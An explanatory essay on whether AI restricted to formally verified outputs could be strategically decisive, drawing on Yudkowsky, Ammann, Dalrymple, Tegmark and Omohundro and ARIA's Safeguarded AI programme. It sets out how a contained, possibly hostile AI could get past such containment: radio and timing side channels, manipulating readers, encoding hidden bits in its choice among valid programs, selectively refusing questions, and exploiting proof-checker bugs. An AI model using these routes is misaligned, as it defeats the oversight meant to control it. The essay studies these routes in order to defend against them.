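# Whether AI limited to machine-checkable outputs can deliver decisive strategic value

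## What a machine-checkable output is and what would count as decisive

Formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically that a program, a chip design or a control system does what a written description requires, in every case the description covers. Its best-known products include an operating-system kernel and a C compiler, but most programmers have never used it. People who worry about advanced AI have taken it up because a small program can check a mathematical proof, and the result is the same whoever wrote the proof. In principle, people could therefore use a powerful AI system without trusting it, provided they used only work that came with a proof.

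An AI limited to machine-checkable outputs cannot give advice or explain itself, and some writers have concluded that what it can still produce is useless. Others think that verified software alone could make the systems society depends on much harder to attack. Judging these claims requires knowing what a machine-checked proof covers and deciding how much value would count as decisive.

### Why checking is easier than finding

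A formal proof is a sequence of steps in a fixed symbolic language, where each step must follow from an axiom or from earlier steps by one of a short list of rules. A checking program compares each step with the rules, so its work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the proof. Finding a proof is harder because a prover faces many legal moves at each point and most of them don't lead to a proof. With ten plausible moves at each of twenty steps, there are 10^20 candidate sequences, but a checker given the right one examines only twenty steps. Real provers rule out many candidates early and real proofs run much longer, but finding a proof remains much harder than checking it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) compares the difference to finding a needle in a haystack and then confirming that it is a needle. The paper adds that a few hundred lines of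 human-written code can do the checking.

Fermat's Last Theorem (no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2) went without a proof for more than 350 years. Andrew Wiles presented one in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap, which took about a year to close. In August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the company's model Claude wrote out a simplified version of Wiles's argument in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant with a built-in checker that can verify proofs. This took 11 days and produced 13 million lines, which nobody has to read because the checker can verify them. Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics, is less than a fifth of that size, and one independently written checker verifies all of Mathlib in about 37 minutes, according to the timings in Lean's *Checker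 "kiota"*.

Whether a formal proof is valid depends only on the text and the rules, so it doesn't matter whether the author is a careful mathematician, a random generator or a deceptive AI. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models can therefore hallucinate while writing proofs without doing harm, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again. Proof assistants were designed this way long before language models, following what is called the de Bruijn criterion. A large, untrusted apparatus searches for proofs, and a tiny trusted core, the kernel, checks them (*The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*). Readers of a plan in English have to judge for themselves whether it is sound, and a cleverer author can mislead them.

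### A sorting routine, specified badly and then well

Suppose someone asks an untrusted AI for a routine f that sorts lists of numbers, and requires only that the output be in ascending order. Formally, for every input list xs, no item in f(xs) may be greater than the item after it. The AI writes a routine that ignores its input and always returns the empty list. It also supplies a one-line proof that the routine meets the requirement, because an empty list has no two items that could be out of order. The proof is correct and any sound checker will accept it, even though the routine is worthless.

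The requirement here is the *specification*, the precise statement of what an output must do or must never do. The one-line proof is a *certificate*, a proof or other mathematical object that comes with the output and that a program can check without trusting whoever produced it. The *specification gap* is the difference between what the proof established and what the person wanted.

A second clause can fix this by requiring the output to contain the same items as the input. If that means only that every number in one list occurs somewhere in the other, a routine could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and pass. University of Maryland's *Sorting* instead requires every possible value to occur exactly as often in the output as in the input. Under this requirement, the empty-list routine fails on every input except the empty list, so no valid certificate for it exists.

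A routine that really sorts needs a longer certificate. Insertion sort sets the first number aside, sorts the rest, then inserts the first number where it belongs. The certificate is a proof by induction on the length of the list. An empty list is already sorted. If the routine correctly sorts every list of n numbers, then given a list of n + 1, it correctly sorts the last n. Inserting the first number where it belongs keeps the list sorted, raises the count of that number by one and changes no other count. So the routine also works for n + 1 numbers, and therefore for lists of any length. In *Verified Insertion Sort in Rocq*, Frade uses another proof assistant, Rocq, to define a single function that contains both the sorting instructions and the proof that the result is a sorted rearrangement of the input.

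The repaired specification still leaves a gap because it doesn't limit running time. Insertion sort can need about half a trillion comparisons to sort a list of a million numbers, but its certificate is as valid as that of a much faster routine.

The guarantee also depends on things outside the proof. The compiler has to translate the routine faithfully, and the processor has to run it as its makers intended. The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold (specification, checker, compiler, hardware, assumptions about the environment). The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 experiment on lean-zip, a file-compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. The blogger removed the proofs and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then had Claude attack the remaining code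 by feeding it malformed files in more than 105 million runs. Claude found no memory errors in the program's own code. It did find a way to crash the part that reads archive files, which had no specification, and a buffer overflow (a write past the end of reserved memory) in the Lean runtime, which is in the trusted base of every Lean program.

### The proof-only restriction

The proof-only restriction is the rule that no output leaves the AI without a certificate that it meets a specification people have chosen. People first write the specification in a formal language and store it where the AI cannot alter it. The AI then searches, by any method, for an output and a matching certificate. Both go to the proof checker, a small program that accepts or rejects certificates. People use the outputs the checker accepts and discard the rest unread, and the AI may try again.

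Much of this machinery exists. The Lean manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. Someone writes the theorem in a trusted file. Comparator builds the AI's submission inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, then takes the finished proof outside, replays it through the kernel and confirms that it proves the theorem in the trusted file. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote a one-line statement of the goal and no other mathematics. Claude's agents wrote tens of thousands of intermediate statements, some of them false at first, and comparator and a second external checker, nanoda, then checked the result. A false intermediate statement wastes time but cannot make the conclusion wrong, because a sound checker will never accept a proof of it. The project did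 not test confinement, because the agents also sent the staff progress reports in English, which a proof-only restriction would block.

Even after comparator has run, users still take several things on trust, according to the manual: Lean's logic, the kernel, comparator itself, the sandbox, and the wording of the theorem in the trusted file. The kernel failed in July 2026. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a malicious program could get it to accept a proof of any statement, even when users followed the comparator procedure. Nanoda did not have that bug, but it had another, and the researcher Ramana Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Kumar had already published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers, that relied on the kernel bug. By their own account, excerpted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean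 kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers pushed a fix within an hour of the formal report. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) warns that the option to let Lean run compiled code instead of checking step by step adds the compiler to the trusted base.

In ordinary mathematics, these flaws are rare and quickly fixed. They matter more here because the proposal is meant for an AI that may be smarter than the people overseeing it and may be looking for such a flaw. The natural defence is to run several checkers that different people wrote from scratch. Lean (2026) already lists kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and compares their results to expose bugs. An attacker then needs a single proof that every checker wrongly accepts, which is harder, though Kumar managed it with two checkers.

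How much information leaves the AI's containment depends on the kind of output. For a theorem, people can delete the proof after checking it and keep only the fact that the statement is provable. To use a program, they have to release all of it, and since many different programs nearly always meet the same specification, the AI still chooses which one they get.

Four kinds of output come up in these discussions, each with its own sort of certificate:

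- Code: a proof that the program meets its specification on every permitted input, for instance that a translation from the language C into Rust behaves exactly like the original.
- Hardware designs: a proof that the circuit, in every state it can reach, does what the chip's reference description requires.
- Control policies, the rules that turn sensor readings into commands for a drone or a power plant: a proof that the system, once inside a safe range of conditions, never leaves it.
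- Mathematics: a formal proof of the stated theorem.

The sorting routine needed no account of the outside world, because its specification related only inputs to outputs, but a drone that must not hit anyone does need one. Dalrymple and colleagues built their framework, "guaranteed safe AI", for such cases. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain about them. A *safety specification* sets out which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* supplies a guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the model, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the model is. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Over a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand,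 and 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million. The framework is broader than the proof-only restriction, since its verifier may also deliver a bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that improves with more computing. But Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an AI that interacts only with a theorem prover and can do nothing except add to a library of formal facts, which is very close to the restriction.

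### Three standards of value

The least demanding standard is commercial usefulness. Kleppmann argues that for most systems, bugs have cost less than the proofs that would have prevented them, so hardly anyone has written such proofs. He expects AI to make proofs cheap enough to reverse this and make verification routine. That could be worth money to firms, for instance by giving them flawless payroll programs, without having any bearing on catastrophe.

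A second standard is a large gain in *resilience*, the ability of society's systems to withstand attack, misuse and accident without catastrophic loss. Meeting it depends on which systems people verify and how many, and sales are a poor guide to either. Kleppmann acknowledges that users bear most of the cost of bugs, while developers decide whether to pay for proofs. Some of the software that most people depend on may therefore go unverified if the decision is left to the market.

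The most demanding standard is the *pivotal act*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for an action that by itself removes most of the danger from later, unsafe AI systems. The definition on LessWrong, a forum where much of this theory developed, is deliberately narrow, because almost any research can be called relevant to the fate of the world if a long enough chain of "could help" is allowed. The page illustrates the threshold with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red ones good and black ones bad, and cards are dealt until an ace turns up. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10 per cent red to 90 per cent red would be pivotal, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent would be highly desirable but not pivotal.

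The same page applies this test to an extreme form of the proof-only restriction, an oracle that only proves pre-chosen theorems of set theory. People check each proof and then throw it away. The oracle could greatly advance mathematics, which is useful for making AI safe. But it would be one contribution among many, and the race to build more powerful AI would go on as before. The page leaves open that somebody may yet think of a use for the oracle that changes this.

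Kleppmann's prediction that verification will pay for itself is compatible with the page's claim that one kind of proof machine would not settle the future. The disagreement between advocates of resilience and advocates of pivotal acts is only partly about words. The essay *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* agrees that humanity should make a large change of course to become safer, but objects to seeking the whole change from a single act by a single institution or AI system. By that reasoning, thousands of organisations replacing vulnerable software over several years could amount to a pivotal change, although no single replacement would. LessWrong's definition does not exclude this outright, since it also covers events that drastically raise the probability of a good outcome. The remaining disagreement is about the size of the effect.

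*Decisive value* means benefit large enough to change whether the world gets safely through the arrival of very powerful AI. A pivotal act has decisive value by definition, and commercial success is no evidence of it. Whether greater resilience counts is harder to judge. If every phone and power station ran on verified software, someone worried about ransomware and sabotage would call that a transformation. Someone worried about a superintelligent system that another developer builds two years later, and that can persuade people or buy what it needs, might say that little had changed. They could agree on every fact about the software and still disagree about its value because they are worried about different losses.

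## The view that a safe proof machine would be useless

The oracle that only proves pre-chosen theorems comes from an imagined conversation. Yudkowsky, in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, has a character called Alice propose an AI that seems safe because it can do so little, while another, Bob, looks for what could still go wrong. Alice adds restrictions until Bob runs out of dangers. He then asks what the machine is for. (Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is a standard list of axioms from which nearly all of ordinary mathematics follows.)

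### How Alice makes the machine safe

Alice first proposes an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that its safety depends on how well its builders can make it want to do nothing else, and that the restriction makes it less useful. An AI that could act in the world and build its own nanotechnology might stop other AIs from becoming superintelligent, at least for a while. An AI that only answers questions is much less likely to do this, unless people ask it how to build the nanotechnology, which brings the danger back.

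Alice moves the computer to a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and a single radio link to Earth. Bob points out that the AI's computations affect the currents in the transistors, and the radio waves depend on those currents. Alice puts the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about the hardware. The rest of the dialogue is in note form and marked as work in progress. Bob says the AI could manipulate the people who read its answers. Alice won't tell it that people exist, but Bob thinks it could deduce a lot from its own code. Alice limits the answers to a few bits. When Bob objects that the timing of a reply also carries information, she controls the timing too. She would ask the AI which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger. Bob answers that a hostile AI could pick whichever policy helps a later hostile AI.

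In Alice's last version, people choose the theorems in advance and the AI submits proofs in ZF. A verifier outputs a single 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys it. Bob agrees that this "might actually work" but says it is now useless.

Alice suggests asking the machine whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable. (The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude found a proof in November 2026, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).) Bob asks how that would save the world. Alice says the machine could take mathematics further than people would in two hundred years, and Bob calls this one more contribution to a big pool. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff study the theory of safe AI. He says they have hardly ever known exactly which theorem they wanted proved, except for perhaps a week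 at a time. If they had always had Alice's machine, he says, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead but theirs would be ahead by only "maybe a week or a month", because most of their work is thinking up the theorems.

### What Bob assumes

Bob assumes that making an AI safer means giving up some of its capability. The notes after the dialogue add that people tend to overestimate how much safety a restriction provides, and that once they have given up enough capability to be safe, the AI often has no obvious use. Yudkowsky returned to this problem in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay on MIRI's website. He writes that a sponge is very safe, but building one doesn't stop another company from destroying the world six months later.

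The trade-off applies to Alice's last machine, which discards everything except one bit. The proof-only restriction is looser because people keep the programs they have checked. Even Alice's machine can do more than Bob acknowledges. A comment under Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, another copy of the dialogue, describes the machine as equivalent to a good SAT solver, a program that looks for values of true-or-false variables that make a formula true. People can ask whether there is a solution that starts with 1, or one that starts with 0, and continue digit by digit. With two questions per digit, they could recover a thousand-digit solution in two thousand questions. A computer program is also a string of digits, so the same method could extract a verified program from a machine that only answers yes or no.

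Bob also assumes that general progress, however large, isn't pivotal. In a September 2021 conversation, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that if proving theorems were enough for a pivotal act, without anyone having to explain the theorems to people, this would "immediately trump everything else" as a line of research. He imagined aliens who would hand over a safe superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem in number theory. A fairly shallow AI that had memorised a vast number of proof patterns might then be enough. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* collects his remarks from the debate, including one that a superhuman theorem prover without goals of its own would plausibly be much easier to build. He warned that skill at proofs might carry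 over to manipulating people, but his main objection is that nobody has named a theorem that would save the world.

Whether thinking up theorems is the hard part depends on the field. Bob's estimate of a week or month is a guess about one small institute whose researchers were still looking for the right concepts. An engineer who wants to know whether an operating system can leak one user's files to another already has a statement to prove and lacks the proof, so Bob's estimate isn't evidence of how much that engineer would gain. The estimate is more persuasive for the problem Bob cares about, proving that an AI is safe, because the theorem needs a definition of "safe", and anyone who could write one would have done much of the research already. Better provers don't obviously help people write that definition. *The Month AI Conquered Math*, published by The Algorithmic Bridge, quotes OpenAI's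 Noam Brown as saying after a run of AI proofs in 2026 that the company's model wasn't building new branches of mathematics.

### Whether people can check an output that would save the world

Point 30 of *AGI Ruin* is a more general argument against relying on checked outputs. If people can't already carry out a pivotal act, an AI's plan for one must draw on knowledge they lack, at least the knowledge that a certain series of actions leads to the world they want. People then can't work out everything the plan would do from their own knowledge. An AI whose plans they could follow completely would be much weaker than they are in that field. Yudkowsky concludes that no output is both "humanly checkable" and strong enough to save the world. Elsewhere in the list, he imagines showing an air conditioner's design to someone from the thirteenth century, who still wouldn't understand why the air comes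 out cold because the design relies on physics nobody knew then.

Part of this argument does not apply to machine-checked outputs because, as Tegmark and Omohundro stress in *Provably safe systems* (2023), people need to understand only the specification, whatever the AI's motives. The Riemann proof came as about 17 million lines of code with no paper to explain it, yet two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day.

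The difficulty returns when the specification is about the world. If the thirteenth-century customer demands a proof that the air will come out cold, the proof has to start from some account of how gases and heat behave, and his own account doesn't imply that result. He can use the inventor's physics, but then he is trusting the inventor. Similarly, a certified plan for preventing dangerous AI would need a formal model of governments, companies and rival AIs, and people would have to judge that model without a proof. Point 30 therefore still applies to such plans, but not to a verified operating system, which isn't meant to prevent dangerous AI by itself.

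In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, also an AI safety researcher, rejects point 30 more broadly. He argues that checking work is far easier than producing it in virtually every field, and that this probably holds for AI contributions to safety research as well. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* tentatively attributes most of its author's disagreement with him to this belief. The case for machine-checked outputs doesn't depend on who is right, because it needs Christiano's claim to hold only for formal proofs.

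### Attempts to name a use

Omohundro takes almost the opposite view to Bob's. In a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), he says an AI that accepts only formal specifications and returns only solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved.

The forum post *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* gives twenty candidates, including encryption that a quantum computer can't break, programs whose effects stay within a limited space and time, the best possible design for an AI chip, a chatbot that is provably "helpful, harmless and honest", profitable stock trading and the existence of God. For the alignment problem itself, the post proposes defining an AI as aligned if a simulation of all living humans, given unlimited time to study the world the AI made, would agree that it is aligned.

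Commenters objected that people couldn't state most items on the list formally. One pointed out that researchers had spent years trying to specify a much simpler goal, an AI that just makes diamonds, and that an AI able to finish that work would be more than a theorem prover. The post does assume more than a prover, because its oracle also turns loosely worded problems into formal ones and explains its proofs in plain language. The proof-only restriction forbids such explanations. The author replied that the list was meant only to refute the claim that provers "would not help at all", and estimated that two or three items were practical with systems built before the singularity (the point at which AI progress runs beyond human control or prediction). The author considered the Collatz conjecture, which can be stated in one line, the easiest to formalise, but the post's only argument for its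 usefulness is that a proof might lead to other mathematical breakthroughs.

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* runs into the same problem while trying to answer *AGI Ruin*. It rates software and hardware built to a specification as "pretty clearly possible, but probably not pivotal". Molecular machines would be pivotal, but it's unclear whether anyone could specify them mathematically. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* proposes earning $100 billion or more with the AI's help, paying for an international agency that watches for dangerous AI research, and persuading governments to ban that research. A commenter replied that this was two plans, one for making money and one for using it to save the world. A billionaire or a government could provide the money today, and the proof machine has little to do with the second plan, which is the harder one.

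None of these attempts produces the theorem Yudkowsky asked for. Several identify useful things that people could specify, such as secure software, encryption and chips. These fall short only because none would be pivotal on its own.

### Whether one act has to do everything

Christiano thinks the test is wrong. He writes that "no particular act needs to be pivotal" for the risk to fall a great deal, and that looking for one leads to unrealistic plans. AI can help by speeding up safety research, demonstrating the danger, and using up the easy opportunities that a hostile AI might otherwise exploit to grow. He is writing about aligned AI, so not all of this applies to a machine that nobody trusts, but the last point partly does. If a hostile AI would spread by breaking into badly written software, replacing that software with verified code would leave it fewer targets, even if an untrusted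 machine wrote the code.

*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* gives the example of a far more secure internet combined with a network of electromagnetic-pulse emitters that disable any computer apparently running a rogue AI. Many states and companies would build this system piece by piece. In a comment, Yudkowsky asked what "way more secure" meant, and whether superhuman AIs would have to rewrite everything to be "formally unhackable", even against flaws in the memory chips. He also asked who would run the emitters, and what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers.

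A proof-only AI could do the rewriting, if people can specify it. The emitters need political agreement, which a certificate can't provide. Bob would still object that better software doesn't stop the next developer, but that objection is weaker against someone who only wants to make that developer's AI less destructive or give people more time to respond.

### Leaving the AI nothing to choose

Near the end of the dialogue, Alice suggests letting the machine propose theorems too, for instance by outlining an AI design and proving something about it. Bob fears that it would hide a trick that lets it take over. Choosing what it proves would give it many ways to influence how people build later AIs.

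Similarly, the AI can convey information through its choice among programs that meet the same specification. If a program has 200 places where either of two instructions would do, there are 2^200 versions of it, all of which pass the checker. The choice of version can carry 200 bits, enough for 25 characters of text.

Ammann replies by requiring a second proof, that the solution is the only one. The AI can then only give the unique correct answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit. Where uniqueness is too hard to prove, she would limit how much information the choice can carry. If k answers are acceptable and the AI must give one of them, its choice carries at most log₂ k bits, or log₂(k + 1) if it may also decline. With 1,024 acceptable answers, either limit is about ten bits.

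*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* suggests making the answer unique by asking for the shortest one, with ties broken alphabetically. The AI then has to prove that nothing shorter works. For a program 1,000 bits long, that means ruling out more than 10^300 shorter bit strings. A proof can rule out many at once, but for some specifications the axioms can't settle which program is shortest. Limiting the length of both program and certificate makes the search finite. The essay would then use an interactive proof, in which the checker sends the AI random challenges that a false claim has only a tiny chance of passing, but it doesn't settle how much extra computing this would take.

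Even when a question has only one valid answer, the AI can refuse to give it. It could answer some questions and not others to steer people into following the plan it wants, a problem that the essay calls potentially fatal. People could switch to another AI or commit in advance to a list of questions, but the list is only useful if they already know roughly what direction to take. Small leaks also add up to 10,000 bits over a thousand answers at ten bits each, and a commenter on Ammann's essay noted that nobody knows how many bits people can safely receive from a hostile AI.

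A stricter rule leaves the machine able to produce less. It doesn't reduce the value of theorems, because people can discard the proofs. It limits software much more, because the shortest program is rarely the fastest or the easiest to maintain, and any other quality people want must be specified and proved. Another commenter asked Ammann what fraction of economically valuable work has solutions that people could verify as both correct and unique. An operating system almost certainly doesn't qualify. It could pass under a looser limit, but it has millions of lines of code, and the AI would have a choice in so many of them that the limit would have to let it encode a very long message.

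## The view that verified outputs could make society resilient

A verified operating system fails Yudkowsky's test because installing it doesn't stop another developer from building a dangerous AI. Those who favour resilience accept this limitation. They would replace thousands of vulnerable systems, starting with those through which a hostile AI, or a person using one, could do the most damage.

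### Flaws that a powerful AI would find

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue in *Provably safe systems* that if a safety property of a computer system has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AI may well find it, and will use it if the AI or its controller is malicious. They base the first claim on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle someone could list every state it can reach and check that none of them lets an intruder read a protected file. If every state passes, the completed check is a proof, so if no proof exists, some reachable state must fail, and some series of inputs leads to it.

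This establishes that every safe system has a proof, but not that anyone can find it. A single kilobyte of memory has more than 10^2,466 possible states, so nobody can list them all, and practical verification depends on arguments that cover huge numbers of states at once. A program that nobody has managed to verify may still be safe. In his comment on Ammann's essay, Omohundro makes the more cautious claim that a complex system without a proof is "very likely to be unsafe". That is a claim about how well people build things, and experience supports it. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that embarrassing flaws keep turning up even in ssh and bash, which administrators everywhere use to log in to computers and control them.

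Many security flaws do no harm because nobody has found them. Finding them takes skilled work, and an attacker who already has one way into a company has little reason to look for ten more. If AI makes the search easy, defenders can no longer rely on flaws going unnoticed. Tegmark and Omohundro also doubt that people could fall back on test results or their own judgement, since a hostile AI could manufacture evidence and manipulate beliefs, though it could not make a false theorem provable.

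But one of their own examples illustrates the specification gap. They write that for 15 years, the code that prevented an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. During that time, engineers could have produced a valid proof that the lock opened only to the correct code, even though the code was easy to guess.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose building the checking into machines. Certain chips would run only *proof-carrying code*, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in the 1990s. This is software that comes with a proof that it complies with specified rules. Secure hardware inside drones, laboratory equipment and chip factories would check each action against a set of formal rules before allowing it. Tegmark and Omohundro prefer this to human guards, whom an AI might persuade, bribe or blackmail. They would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories,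 then protect the chips that run advanced AI, the factories that make those chips and their supply chains. They expect all this to be expensive, and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. The world economy produced about $105 trillion a year at the time.

The paper's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). In the full proposal, the only AGI anyone deploys is itself proof-carrying code, mostly ordinary software extracted from neural networks, and every maker of powerful hardware has to block all other AGI. This would require worldwide regulation as well as proofs. The argument about flaws also supports a more modest proposal. A verified controller protects a power station even if no other country takes part, and most of the later case for resilience rests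 on benefits of this kind.

### What Ammann expects to protect

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* claims much less than "the only path". She denies that the approach is a panacea and specifies the range of AI capability it is meant for. The least capable systems in that range could greatly help malicious people cause large-scale harm, and the most capable could discover and exploit new physical principles just by computing. An AI in this range might manipulate the people who talk to it, copy itself to outside computers or improve itself, so she wants to get useful work from it while keeping it in a secure container.

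The upper limit makes sense because a proof that a container holds depends on the physics in the model. David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, thinks the limit is a long way off. In July 2026, in the *Alignment with Awakening* episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, he guessed that a container could hold even a superintelligence for another 20 or 30 years. He would let the superintelligence solve only problems with a single correct answer, which he estimated account for 5 to 12 per cent of GDP.

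According to Ammann, the method suits areas that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids, supply chains and some research processes. It doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. Nor does it suit problems that depend on what particular individuals do, unless there are enough people for their differences to average out. For example, an engineer can put a reliable upper limit on a city's evening demand for electricity, but can't reliably predict whether a particular employee will open a malicious attachment.

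Her list of strategic uses begins with verified hardware, which nearly every other guarantee depends on. AI would then rewrite vulnerable software on a large scale, and verified systems would protect power, water, transport and supply chains. She also hopes for a "civilisational immune system" that combines DNA screening with the rapid manufacture of antibodies. She thinks the software alone would matter greatly, because it might let defenders leave the "cyber cat-and-mouse game entirely" instead of finding and patching bugs forever.

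Ammann agrees with critics that each of these applications is narrow, but argues that the process for producing them is general, so people could repeat it until the results covered a wide area. This is plausible for the parts that can be reused, such as the modelling language, the checker and the AI's skill at finding proofs, but specifications are harder to reuse. A water company can't use the rules for a railway signal, and someone who understands water treatment has to read whatever replaces them. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a research programme she now directs, Ammann acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions. The programme is funding tools that look for surprising consequences and hidden assumptions, so that a small team can audit the work of many AI agents. If those tools work less well than hoped,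 the supply of competent auditors will limit how far Ammann's narrow applications can spread.

The protection would also extend to AI itself. One commenter on her 2025 essay imagined a developer with a well-behaved AI powerful enough to help slow down everyone else's dangerous research. The plan would fail if another state stole a copy and used it for its own purposes, and the commenter thought no leading laboratory was close to being able to stop a determined state from doing so. Better-secured computers could help the developer keep control of the AI, though they wouldn't make the AI trustworthy.

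### Certificates between parties who distrust each other

Ammann's other main argument is that machine-checkable certificates could help rival states verify agreements. Suppose two states promise not to train any AI with more than a certain amount of computing. Each could test the other's models, but interpreting the results would require a lot of commercially and militarily sensitive information about the models and the tests. If the promise is formal enough, each state can instead issue a certificate that it complied, which the other runs through a checker written by its own engineers.

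Ammann adds that the certificate can keep the underlying facts secret if it is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces the checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A common illustration is convincing a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, differ in colour. The friend hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and the chance of being right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. Twenty right answers therefore convince him that the colours differ, without revealing which ball is red.

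For the computing limit, a state would first publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its computer records, which reveals nothing about them but prevents anyone from changing them later. It would then prove that the computing recorded there adds up to less than the limit. Its rival would learn that the total was low enough, but not what the computers had done.

This proof covers only the records, but the rival cares about the machines. Critics ask how anyone can know that the computer described in a proof matches the physical machine, which could have a backdoor or a manufacturing defect. Ammann proposes using cryptographic signatures to tie the proof to a particular device, and tamper-resistant hardware to protect that device. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* (Ammann, 2025) proposes privacy-preserving checks within the hardware that runs AI. A state could still keep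 a second set of computers without such hardware, and finding them would take inspectors or spies. Ammann's 2026 thesis treats the transfer of proofs between organisations as an open research problem, and notes that a proof's value is limited by "the set of parties willing to act on it".

Certificates can therefore make a promise easier to check, but the parties must first want to make it. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built a research programme partly on the hope that they would want to.

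### The agreement ARIA hoped for

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page puts the programme's budget at £59 million. Dalrymple (2024), *Safeguarded AI*, written when he was the programme's director, sets out the original plan. Frontier AI (the most capable AI of the day) would help people build a "gatekeeper", which would let an autonomous AI act only within agreed limits. One component would help experts write the world model and the safety specification. Another would search for proofs that the probability of harm stayed below a set limit, and a third would retrain a powerful model into a smaller system easier to verify.

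Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration, such as balancing an electricity grid, would persuade governments and companies to use advanced AI only in this way for a limited period. During that period, they would use the verified systems to strengthen society against rogue AI. Once the defences were good enough, they could safely lift the restriction. He thought the plan could attract wide agreement if the restricted period lasted less than 15 years and restricted AI delivered more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI.

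An appendix sets this out as a game between two players, each of whom chooses restricted or mainstream AI. An accident is worth 0, and winning the race with mainstream AI that turns out well is worth 1. Restriction lasts T years, during which AI earns only a fraction α₀ of what it otherwise would, and later years count for less because of a 5.33 per cent discount rate. If γ = 1/1.0533, the fraction of the total value that a restricted player keeps is

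α = γ^T + α₀(1 − γ^T).

The first term is the value of everything after the restriction ends, and the second is the value AI produces while it lasts. With ten years and 16.9 per cent, α is about 66 per cent.

Dalrymple thought that people in 2024 expected restriction to take 30 years and to earn 3 per cent, which makes α about 23 per cent. He classed this as a deadlock, in which neither player wants restriction, even if it is mutual. He hoped that after a successful programme they would expect 13 years and 6 per cent, which would raise α to about 54 per cent. That would turn the game into a *stag hunt*, where each player does best by cooperating if the other does too. A stag hunt doesn't guarantee cooperation, because a player who expects the other to race should race as well.

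The result also depends on how dangerous the players think mainstream AI is. In Dalrymple's calculation for a ten-year restriction, a low probability of accident produces a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would gain from mutual restriction but each does better by breaking it. As the probability rises, the game becomes a stag hunt, and eventually the players have no conflict. ARIA could hope to change the first two numbers by building better tools, but it had much less influence over how dangerous people thought mainstream AI was.

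### From a gatekeeper to resilience

The programme changed direction in November 2025, when it cancelled the competition for its machine-learning track. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. A dedicated team to train AI for the programme's tools now seemed much less valuable, because commercial models would probably acquire the skills anyway. He already thought it more likely than not that he would reject every applicant. ARIA moved the £18 million meant for this work to the modelling and proof tools, and widened their purpose from control systems to software, chips and other areas. As a first demonstration, Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose communications have moved from their own wires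 to the internet.

A few months later, ARIA also dropped its planned second round of projects on control systems and turned to cybersecurity. The dropped projects were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. The programme page explains that ARIA had started from the hypothesis that developers might keep AI with dangerous uses from the public, and that rapid progress had proved this false. A safe way to use powerful AI protects the world less if anyone can also buy access to an unsafe one. Ammann took over as director that spring. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) describes the change as part of the agency's practice of giving directors fixed terms.

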